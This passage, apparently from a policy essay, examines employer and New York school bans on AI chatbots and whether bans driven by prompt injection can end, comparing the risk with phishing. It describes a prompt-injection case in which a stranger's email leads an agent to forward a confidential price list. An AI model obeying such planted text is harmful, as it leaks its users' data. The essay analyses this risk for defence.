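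It is not clear from the record that distrust of a foreign state makes a ban last longer. If the DeepSeek bans are all still in force, they have lasted about four months longer than JPMorgan's and the House's. But Samsung's ban on American chatbots lasted 15 months longer than any of the DeepSeek bans could have so far.

If a DeepSeek ban lasted much longer, that could also be because the employer still had many other chatbots to use and no pressing reason to reconsider. Samsung's earlier ban covered all chatbots, so the company gave up more as they improved. Not all the South Korean rules were about China. Naver's notice barred employees from using any AI service that stores data on outside servers for work, and did not name DeepSeek.

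Microsoft also bars its staff from using DeepSeek's chatbot. Its president, Brad Smith, cited both the vulnerability of data and Chinese propaganda, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, a company can keep its data in-house by running one on its own servers, but the model's answers could still be slanted.

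### New York's schools, where a ban came back

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, citing concerns about harm to learning and the safety and accuracy of its answers. In May, David Banks, then the schools chancellor, announced that the schools were reversing the ban. He wrote in the education news site Chalkbeat that their first reaction had overlooked the technology's potential. No new contract or safer version of ChatGPT had prompted the change.

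New York City Public Schools (2026) issued guidance on AI for educators in March 2026. On 2 September the city brought back limits in a different form, with a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may run five small pilots with tools the city has vetted, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English.

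The stated reason is again learning. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need teachers and human connection, and told reporters he had yet to see a study showing benefits at these ages, apart from some sponsored research (Fortune, 2026). Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, so this is a rule for pupils more than a workplace ban. It is therefore limited as evidence about employers, who mostly want the work finished and do not mind if staff use AI to do it.

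Unlike the workplace bans in the table, the moratorium has an end date and a panel that will study its effects and publish recommendations. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that a ban of this kind is very difficult to carry out because suppliers are building AI into so many other digital tools. Employers trying to block AI browsers had the same problem with Edge and Chrome.

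### What a contract can and cannot settle

An employer that bans chatbots over data leakage is worried about the chatbot's supplier. If a purchasing employee pastes a price list into the chatbot, the supplier can agree not to train on it and to delete it, and an administrator can turn on the matching setting. The employer also knows whom to sue if the supplier breaks the agreement.

If a stranger's email makes an agent forward the same list, the list leaks even if the supplier has kept every promise about training and deletion. A contract could usefully require the supplier to maintain filters or pay compensation, but if David C is right, no supplier could honestly promise that the agent will always ignore planted text.

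This argument implies that a ban based on prompt injection should be harder to end than Samsung's or JPMorgan's. It is sound up to a point, but the earlier problem was not completely solved. A supplier with a good contract can still be hacked, and staff can still paste documents into a private account. In a survey by the security company ExtraHop, cited by NBC San Diego, many companies said their employees used restricted tools anyway. The employers that lifted their bans had accepted a smaller risk that they could manage.

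### The comparison with phishing

Organisations have long lived with phishing, in which a forged message persuades an employee to give up a password or pay a false invoice. Filters and training reduce the number of successful attacks but have never ended them, and companies still use email because they can hardly work without it. SK Telecom suffered a serious hack in the first half of 2025 but did not take email away from its staff. That September it was reminding them not to open attachments or click links in suspicious emails, The Asia Business Daily reported.

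Companies tolerate phishing partly because they can limit the damage from one mistake. A stolen password is less useful if the login also requires a code from the employee's phone. A false invoice does less harm if someone must call the supplier before changing its bank details. Security agencies assume that some attacks on agents will succeed, so the limits they recommend are also meant to reduce the damage.

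Samsung's change of policy suggests that large employers may accept the risk of prompt injection on similar terms. The company went from banning outside chatbots to offering OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to all its employees in South Korea. It did so even though OpenAI had said six months earlier that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's announcement of the deal does not mention the problem. Samsung may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or it may have been thinking mainly about the terms for handling its data.

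The comparison with phishing has weaknesses. Email was already indispensable when phishing became common, whereas most offices can still manage without an agent. Identical agents can all fail at once, which employees rarely do. Limits can also remove the benefit of using an agent. A company can easily add a telephone call to its payment procedure, but an agent that may not send anything after reading a stranger's email cannot run a mailbox.

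Phishing is still the better comparison for judging whether a ban can end before anyone solves the underlying problem. A ban can end that early if the tool is valuable enough and the organization can tolerate a single failure. Coding agents confined to a test environment may already meet both conditions. An agent that can move money or open every customer's file doesn't meet the second condition, and the history of email gives a bank no reason to accept such an agent.
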